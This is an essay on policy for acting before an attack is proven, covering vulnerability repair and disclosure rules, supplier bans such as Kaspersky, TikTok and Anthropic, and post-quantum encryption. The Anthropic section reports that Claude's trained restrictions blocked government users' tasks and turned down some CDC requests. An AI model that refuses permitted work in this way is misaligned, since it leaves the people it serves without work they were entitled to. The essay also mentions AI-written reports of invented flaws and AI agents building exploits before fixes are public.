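Critics of a rule based on known exploitation object that somebody has to be attacked before anyone else must act. The PHP case shows that nobody has to be harmed first, since an attack on a honeypot can provide the evidence. An attack on anyone in the world can also warn a federal agency. But the warning is of little use if attackers automate the exploit and hit thousands of systems within hours, or if the agency itself is the first target and doesn't notice the intruder.

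CISA's own figures indicate how much agencies could gain by repairing flaws faster. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 42 percent came under attack on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. Out of 1,000 published flaws, at most 40 would be exploited, about 20 of them within two days. An agency that repaired all 1,000 on the third day would be ahead of the attackers on at most 20, or one for every 50 repairs. That could still be worthwhile if each repair took little work and an intrusion would do great harm, but an agency with limited staff may have to delay more urgent repairs to do it.

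Organisations already struggle to repair the flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full repair was 43 days. These figures support repairing known exploited flaws first, and make it hard to defend a return to repairing everything with a high severity score. They are a weaker argument for waiting for evidence of attack when a flaw is exposed, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control, because there are few such flaws and the first attacks could be widespread. The 2026 directive accepts the critics' objection for this group but largely rejects it for other flaws.

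CISA's guidance offers less help when attackers strike before a patch exists. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, criticises the guidance for not addressing flaws that have no patch, or attacks that begin before CISA lists a flaw. An agency can disconnect the affected system, but only if it knows about the flaw.

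## Zero-day disclosure: when to reveal a flaw that nobody is known to have used

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. Telling the maker allows it to write a fix. Telling the public lets users protect themselves, but it also alerts attackers, who may be able to exploit the flaw before a fix is ready. A government may prefer to tell nobody, because its spies and police can use the flaw to get into other people's computers, but this leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

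Even without a known attack, a proof of concept is usually enough to convince a maker that a flaw is real. It is still uncertain whether someone hostile will find the same flaw, and how soon.

### The American process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and neither the maker nor the public knows about it. The charter does not require evidence that anyone has used the flaw. Badly configured systems and products designed without any security fall outside the process.

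The agency that found the flaw recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The National Security Agency, which runs the secretariat, informs the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object. If they object, experts from both sides meet within seven business days to look for a compromise. Unresolved cases go to a board of ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department as well as Commerce and the Treasury. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to a higher level.

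Under the charter, agencies should consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They should weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and consider whether other methods would work as well. They should also consider the harm to relations with companies and allies if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.

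The board discloses a flaw by default, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Once the board decides to disclose, the product's maker should be told within seven business days if possible. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. It can also choose something in between, such as advising users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

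Contracts can override all this if the government has promised a foreign partner or a private seller not to disclose the flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had not bought the technical details, so it had nothing to submit.

Agencies that want to keep a flaw secret formally bear the burden of proof, but they sit on the board that decides, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier cites an NSA director's statement that the government disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it found. That figure counts all flaws equally. A flaw that gives access to millions of computers is valuable to spies for the same reason that it is dangerous to everyone else, so the undisclosed 9 percent may include some of the most dangerous.

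### EternalBlue and the cost of secrecy

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Schneier writes that the government found the flaw before 2014, and cites a Washington Post report that the NSA used the tool for more than five years. Someone then stole the tool. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) dates the company's patch to 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools on 14 April, according to CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions.

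On 12 May criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking each one and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a researcher had not found a way to switch the program off that evening. WannaCry and NotPetya, a second attack that used the leaked tools, each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

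How much of this harm to blame on the NSA's secrecy is debatable. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when the attack began. The National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service devices ran a supported version of Windows but had not been updated, despite official alerts in March and April. Some organisations would have been just as slow after an earlier disclosure. But the patch would have existed years before the theft, and most computers in use by 2017 would probably have had it. Disclosure also helps attackers less than the Shadow Brokers' leak did, because it only hints at how to exploit a flaw, and the leak included working attack code.

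Agencies can lose control of a tool without a public leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that a spy group, which Axios links to China, had been using a variant of an NSA tool since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released the tool itself. Any agency that uses a flaw risks revealing it to its targets. After WannaCry, Microsoft repeated its call for governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them.

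### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

In 2017, two American studies tried to measure how often outsiders find flaws that someone else is keeping secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for RAND, used records of 207 exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016, treating the group as a stand-in for a government. At regular intervals, Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the group's secret flaws had become public, removed those and repeated the count with the rest. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent. The figure was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over all 14 years.

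RAND also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If flaws became public at a constant rate, that would mean about 13.5 percent did so each year, more than twice the 5.7 percent figure. The method probably explains part of the gap, because a median gives little weight to years with many disclosures, and each year's stock included old flaws that had already proved hard to find. The 5.7 percent is therefore better read as a low estimate for a newly found flaw.

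*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often flaws are rediscovered, using public and company records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted a rediscovery when two independent parties reported the same flaw, which in practice happens only before the repair comes out. Overall, 12.7 percent of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for the Android phone system. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was only 3.5 percent, but that figure rests on two cases out of 57, and the records are unreliable. For example, two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, and the project credited only one.

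An earlier version of the study put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. Herr and colleagues also suggested in it that flaws the US government kept secret, and others then rediscovered, might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They later learned that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. In the revision, they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox and dropped the calculation about US government secrets.

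The studies' results differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from specialists who wanted working exploits, over half of them for software whose code is secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and makers often pay for reports, so many people search the same places. The definitions also differ. RAND asked whether a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues asked whether a second person reported a flaw the maker already knew about. Their method misses attackers who never report anything and anyone who would have found the flaw after it was repaired.

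Neither study measured how often a hostile government or criminal finds a flaw that an agency is keeping, which is the figure the American process most needs. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out that rival spies may search different products, which would make RAND's figure too high. The figure also leaves out theft, which would make it too low. Clary still thought the results suggested that an honest process might disclose very little. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, the head of a company that sells exploits disagreed with RAND, saying that in his experience the average life of a zero-day is about one year.

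### What the rate does to the value of a secret

Disclosure can be treated as a precaution under the decision rule, where C is the value of the intelligence the government gives up and L is the loss from an attack that disclosure would prevent. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth $10 million a year, and an attack by a second finder would cost the country $100 million. If every second finder attacks, keeping the flaw secret for a year is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery that year is below 10 percent.

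| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance within five years | Expected loss in the first year | Net value of keeping the flaw for a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | $5.7 million | +$4.3 million |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 49% | $12.7 million | −$2.7 million |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 71% | $21.9 million | −$11.9 million |

The two studies therefore support opposite decisions about the same flaw. Other assumptions matter just as much. If half of all second finders are honest researchers who report the flaw, the expected loss at 12.7 percent falls to about $6.4 million and secrecy is again the better choice. Secrecy is also the better choice more often if many users would never install the repair. Adding a 5 percent yearly chance of theft favours disclosure, because it raises RAND's rate to a combined risk of 10.4 percent, just past the break-even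 point. For a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, where the possible loss ran to billions of dollars, a combined risk well below 1 percent would have favoured disclosure at this intelligence value.

### Deadlines that replace judgement

Private researchers rarely have the information for such a calculation, and a maker that wants more time can always argue that its case is special. Many researchers therefore follow a fixed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It can move the date if attacks have begun, the threat is unusually serious, or the fix requires changing an established standard, as it might for a weakness in encryption.

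Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in many companies' products, gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw, even without evidence that anyone has used it. Its *90+30 policy* adds 30 days for users to install a repair that arrives in time. If the maker releases the repair on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no repair by day 90, the team publishes them then, unless the maker can finish by day 104 and obtains a short extension. When the team finds evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

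The team has changed the details several times. Willis (2020) wrote that for its first five years the team mainly aimed to make companies fix flaws faster. A year later, Willis (2021) announced the extra 30 days, during which the team would hold back technical details while users updated. Google defended the system's rigidity in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, saying that a fair and consistent policy outweighs the inconvenience to a small number of makers. A fixed rule will sometimes expose users to a flaw that the maker would have fixed with a little more time. But it also makes stalling pointless, a benefit that disappears if the finder often grants exceptions.

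In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the product's maker. According to Willis (2025), the notice names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. One purpose was to alert companies that build on other companies' software, so they could prepare to pass on the repair. The trial continued through 2026 with the 90-day limit unchanged. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

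The rediscovery studies give some idea of the risk during those 90 days. At RAND's rate, someone else would publicly disclose fewer than one flaw in 100. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5 percent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of Android flaws were reported again within three months. Most of these second reports came in the first month, too early for a shorter deadline to have made much difference.

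### Europe's duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products and software sold in the EU to report any flaw in those products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of finding out, and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

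As with CISA's catalogue, the trigger is reliable evidence of exploitation. A proof of concept does not count, though the manufacturer may report one voluntarily. Failed attacks are enough for CISA but may not be enough here. This threshold is high, given that the manufacturer must act urgently but only has to tell the authorities, not publish the technical details.

In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that even this rule would give European agencies a collection of unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal or governments could use themselves. The theft of EternalBlue suggests the worry was reasonable. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries' teams on security grounds. Waiting for evidence of attack at least keeps the collection small and limits it to flaws that attackers already know about.

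### The strain from AI

All these arrangements depend on the assumptions that finding a serious flaw takes rare skill and that a maker can keep up with the reports it receives. AI has weakened both. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, an average of over 300 a day and more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release alone. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws found by Mythos, the model Anthropic first gave to selected organisations under Project Glasswing.

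These counts show how much work repairs now take. They do not measure danger, since attackers use only a small share of known flaws, and every flaw that a maker repairs is one fewer for attackers to find. In one week of November, failures hit the systems of Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the NSA. Hendrix and Faler take these failures as a sign that hurried repairs are breaking things. If so, the drawbacks of the precaution have grown along with the number of flaws.

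Small projects are strained in a different way, by the work of assessing reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes how AI-written reports of invented flaws led him to stop paying for discoveries on 1 February. Later reports were mostly accurate, but there were even more of them. Assessing one takes hours to days, while writing the fix is usually quick. Many of the reports describe ordinary bugs that don't affect security, and few include a fix.

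Stenberg also receives duplicates, because several people run the same AI tools on the same code. Attackers can run those tools too, so the rediscovery rates of 2017 are probably too low for any flaw that current models can find. At a yearly rate of 50 percent, keeping the flaw in the earlier example secret would cost $50 million a year in expected losses to gain $10 million in intelligence. Agencies in the American process are already told to consider how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, so the process does not need a new charter. But an annual review is too slow if that likelihood changes with each new model. The case for disclosure is weaker if a product contains hundreds of flaws that a model can find, because disclosing one protects users very little unless the maker repairs the others as well.

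Flaws have become harder to keep secret between the report and the repair. Open-source developers usually agree on an embargo, a period in which only a few people know about the flaw while they prepare a repair. In 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw before the public repair, when he knew only roughly what it concerned. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond, and the programmer Simon Willison's comment that such speed looks incompatible with existing embargoes. One expert's experience doesn't show how often this happens. But attackers tried to use the PHP flaws four days before the repair in October, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was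 measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

This makes Project Zero's early notices riskier than they were when the trial began. A notice that names a product contains less detail than the rumour Madhavapeddy started from, but an attacker with enough computing power can still use it to decide where to search.

Proposals for reform disagree about how far disclosure should speed up to match AI. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's call for projects to write and release repairs faster. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), from the software company Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI must not displace a process built on human judgement and trust. Both have a point, because a shorter embargo helps only if the repair is ready when it ends. A 30-day limit would not by itself enable a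 project like curl, which spends most of its time assessing reports, to finish repairs in time. Curl would gain more if the people who use AI to find flaws also checked that each one was a real security problem and sent a tested repair with the report.

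## Threat intelligence and the exclusion of suppliers before any proven attack

An agency that buys software has to estimate what the supplier, or a foreign government with power over the supplier, might do with its access, just as an agency that keeps a software flaw secret has to estimate whether an adversary will find it. The buyer may never see an attack that settles the question, because competent spies try not to be noticed. Governments have therefore excluded suppliers based on what those suppliers might do, and American courts have usually allowed it.

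### How analysts judge an adversary

Analysts commonly divide a threat into capability, intent and opportunity. An attacker needs the skill and tools, a reason to use them, and a way to reach the target. The probability of an attack is then a product:

p = P(capability) × P(intent, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both)

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a foreign state could tamper with a product, sees a 10 percent chance that it would want to, and gives it a 50 percent chance of getting access. Multiplying these gives a 4.5 percent probability of an attack. Intent is usually the hardest to estimate. Weapons and hacking tools leave traces, but only a few people may know a leader's plans, and those plans can change in a day. A buyer has little influence over capability or intent, but can take away the opportunity by removing the product.

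Much of the evidence comes from people and intercepted messages, and its quality varies. Many Western agencies grade it with the Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence in 1939. The code uses a letter to rate the source and a number to rate the piece of information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
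| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth cannot be judged |

According to pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The letter grades the source and the number grades the information, because reliable sources sometimes pass on rumours and habitual liars sometimes tell the truth. A grade of 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report, but this confirmation means little if they all got their story from the same person.

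American analysts express their conclusions under Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies.) It fixes the meaning of seven expressions, each with a synonym:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
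| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, which showed the need for a table matching such phrases to numerical odds.

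Confidence is separate from probability. It reflects the quality of the evidence, and so how far the next report might move the estimate. An analyst could call an attack likely with low confidence after one ungraded tip, or with high confidence after years of consistent reporting. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would change it. But it does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have used the terms inconsistently.

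The scale also goes no lower than 1 percent. A cheap precaution against a huge loss can be worth taking at a much lower probability, so a threat rated "remote" can still clearly justify action. In that case, a reader reassured by the word will wrongly decide not to act.

### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, five months before the US invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They had "high confidence" that the weapons programmes were continuing.

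The evidence was much weaker than this wording suggested. Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The nuclear judgement relied on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges. Energy Department experts thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear programme. In the estimate, the agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons but admitted they had "little specific information" about it. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

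A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no sign that political pressure had made analysts change their conclusions, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used them. Analysts had started from the reasonable assumption that Iraq was armed, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that it was much closer to a nuclear weapon than anyone had thought. Having missed that programme, they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In effect they demanded proof that Iraq was unarmed, much as OSHA had wanted industry to prove that benzene was safe. They also misread satellite photographs that seemed to show growing activity at suspected chemical sites, when part of the apparent growth came from the satellites taking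 more photographs.

Congress had already ordered common analytic standards in 2004, after this failure and the attacks of September 2001. The first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007, and the numerical ranges were added in 2015. The ranges would not have prevented the mistake, because the 2002 estimate already stated confidence levels and recorded the dissents. Its readers could not see that a central claim depended on one man whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question.

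### Kaspersky and the risk of access

On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Agencies had 30 days to identify it, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin.

The department's reasons closely match the analysts' scheme. Russia had shown that it could and would hack American institutions. Antivirus software provided the opportunity, because it has to read every file on a computer and can send suspicious ones back to its maker. The department also cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help even if it was honest.

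The department did not publicly prove that anyone had used the product in an attack. In October, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret NSA files on an employee's home computer. Kaspersky replied that its software had flagged the files as malware, as it was designed to, and that the company had deleted its copy. These reports came after the order, so they could not have been its public justification.

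According to Venable's *Kaspersky Labs and DHS' Authority to Blacklist a Brand Name* (2018), Kaspersky Lab had no notice before the Department of Homeland Security issued its order, but the department accepted a written reply before the removals began. The company sued, calling the order an unprecedented and sweeping debarment. By then Congress had passed its own ban, and the company challenged that too, arguing that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial.

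The trial judge dismissed both of Kaspersky's suits, writing in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018) that security depends on acting "swiftly against perceived threats". The D.C. Circuit (2018) agreed. It saw Congress's ban as prevention rather than punishment, because the software had a nontrivial chance of compromising federal systems and the possible damage was great. It did not rule on the quality of the department's evidence, because striking down the department's order would not have helped Kaspersky while Congress's ban remained.

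In this case, C in the decision rule was low, because agencies could easily buy other antivirus software and accounted for a tiny part of Kaspersky's sales. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales to anyone in the United States on much the same theory. It too relied on what Russia could do and published no proof of an attack, although its ban shut the company out of the whole US market.

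### TikTok and predicted harm

A similar argument succeeded against a product with far more users. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The government argued that China could obtain the users' data, for instance to track or blackmail federal employees, and could secretly influence which videos Americans saw.

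TikTok objected that China had neither taken user data through the app nor manipulated its content, and that China had better ways to spy. The government conceded in the lower court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated the app's content in the United States. In 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. This was something like a near miss, since it showed that staff could reach the data, but not that the Chinese state had asked for it.

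The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law that burdens speech must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They found the concern about data collection sufficient to uphold the law, so they did not need the argument about manipulation. China had spent years collecting information on Americans, and its laws can compel companies to cooperate. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance this way, the justices wrote, the prediction that it might was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They cited earlier cases holding that legislators must often forecast events without complete evidence, and that judges should give such forecasts substantial deference.

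TikTok went offline for a few hours around the deadline. President Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture with mostly American investors. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, the most the law allows, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. Critics doubt that the deal ends the operational ties the law was meant to cut. The year's delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the original deadline, though it does not show that the threat was imaginary.

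### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, applied supply-chain law to an American company with no suspected ties to a foreign rival. The armed forces had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Despite these terms, the department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

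In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's contract demands, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had raised about the use of Claude in a military operation.

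In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation. She also ruled that the company did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government had not rebutted this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. The remaining ground was a lack of "trust", which Lin attributed largely to the company's public criticism.

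Lin also compared the department's claims with its conduct. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael told the company in writing that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Other agencies later began using Mythos.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges reached the opposite result under the second law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this required no bad motive. It found "ample support" for the exclusion because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and the dispute over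 the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on the company's views.

The majority was therefore upholding a prediction of refusals, rather than the prediction of wartime sabotage in Michael's memorandum. Unlike sabotage, refusals had at least a short history. The California ruling describes a 2025 example in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

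Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce terms the department considers too restrictive is certain to count as a manipulator. Her objection is strong because, if the assessment leaves out intent, only capability and opportunity remain, and almost every software supplier has both.

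Supporters of the designation answer that the military has to know its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, and a reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military systems. But both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the department had considered.

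On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

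### Deference and the missing error rate

Judges have good reasons to defer. They cannot easily assess an adversary's plans, and publishing the evidence may expose the source who supplied it. Waiting for proof can also allow serious harm. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texan software company. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, the hackers broke into nine federal agencies, and nobody noticed for months. Suspicion of foreign suppliers would not have helped, since SolarWinds was American. A government that only changes what it buys also does limited damage if it is wrong. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Anthropic designation, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

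Judges' deference to the government did more than secret evidence to lower the threshold for action in these rulings. The government had to show that its prediction was reasonable, and a prediction can be reasonable even when the predicted event is unlikely. The government gave the Supreme Court classified material about TikTok, but the justices did not rely on it, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed that because TikTok's lawyers could not see it. Secrecy probably had more effect in Congress, where a House committee voted 50 to 0 for the TikTok bill after a classified hearing.

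Nobody outside government can tell how often predictions that a supplier will be used for an attack are false alarms. By contrast, drug regulators publish how many safety signals lead to a label change, and researchers can check predictions of software attacks against later attempts. The public sees which suppliers a government excludes, but not which ones it investigated and cleared. Excluding a supplier also removes the opportunity for the predicted attack, so nobody can see whether it would have happened. Iraq was unusual because inspectors could check the intelligence about its weapons after the invasion.

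Even a known false-alarm rate would be hard to interpret without the probabilities analysts originally assigned. If they gave each of ten suppliers a 10 percent chance of being used for an attack, and one was, their estimates were sound even though nine of the ten exclusions were unnecessary. Agencies can check internally how well their probabilities match outcomes. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts with what later happened and found the stated probabilities quite accurate and, if anything, too cautious. But those forecasts concerned events that anyone could later observe.

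Countries that keep using an excluded product offer a partial test of the prediction behind the exclusion. If Russia used Kaspersky's software against customers elsewhere, somebody might catch it, which would support the American prediction. Years without a discovery should count only somewhat against the prediction, because Russia might save such access for a few valuable targets or for a war.

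## Replacing encryption before anyone has broken it

An intelligence agency that learned to break a common form of encryption would keep quiet about it. It could also read messages it had intercepted and stored years earlier. Governments have therefore begun to replace the encryption that protects most of the internet, although nobody has publicly shown that they can break it.

### What a quantum computer would break

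Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt what they send. It also produces digital signatures, which show that a website is genuine or that an update comes from the software's maker. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls, cars and power grids among the things this cryptography protects.

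Most systems use one of two methods. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the product of two secret primes. Anyone may know the product, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt or sign messages. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from a known point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. Outsiders can see the resulting point but have no practical way to work out the secret number. For a 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, more than any computer could perform.

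In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption by finding repeating patterns. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For real RSA keys, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find its length quickly. A version of the method works on elliptic curves. Nobody has built a large enough machine, and CyberScoop reports that no one can say for certain when one will arrive.

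### Mosca's inequality

A quantum computer built in 2040 could decrypt traffic recorded in 2026. The NSA warned in 2023 that this could be devastating for information that has to stay secret for a long time. How long information needs to stay secret varies greatly. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't mind if someone can read his Amazon purchases by then.

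The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. An organisation should act now if:

x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and has to stay secret until year x + y. If the break comes sooner, anyone who recorded that message can read it too early. Suppose that migration takes seven years and the break comes in 15:

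| Data | Years of secrecy needed (x) | x + y | Years the last message is readable too early |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping history | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Business plans | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| Medical records | 30 | 37 | 22 |
| Names of secret agents | 75 | 82 | 67 |

The shop could wait seven years before starting. The company with the business plans should have started two years ago, but it can still protect all its plans if it finishes in five years instead of seven. For the medical records and the agents' names, even an instant switch would come too late to protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. It would still protect later messages, so each year of delay lets the attacker record another year of vulnerable messages.

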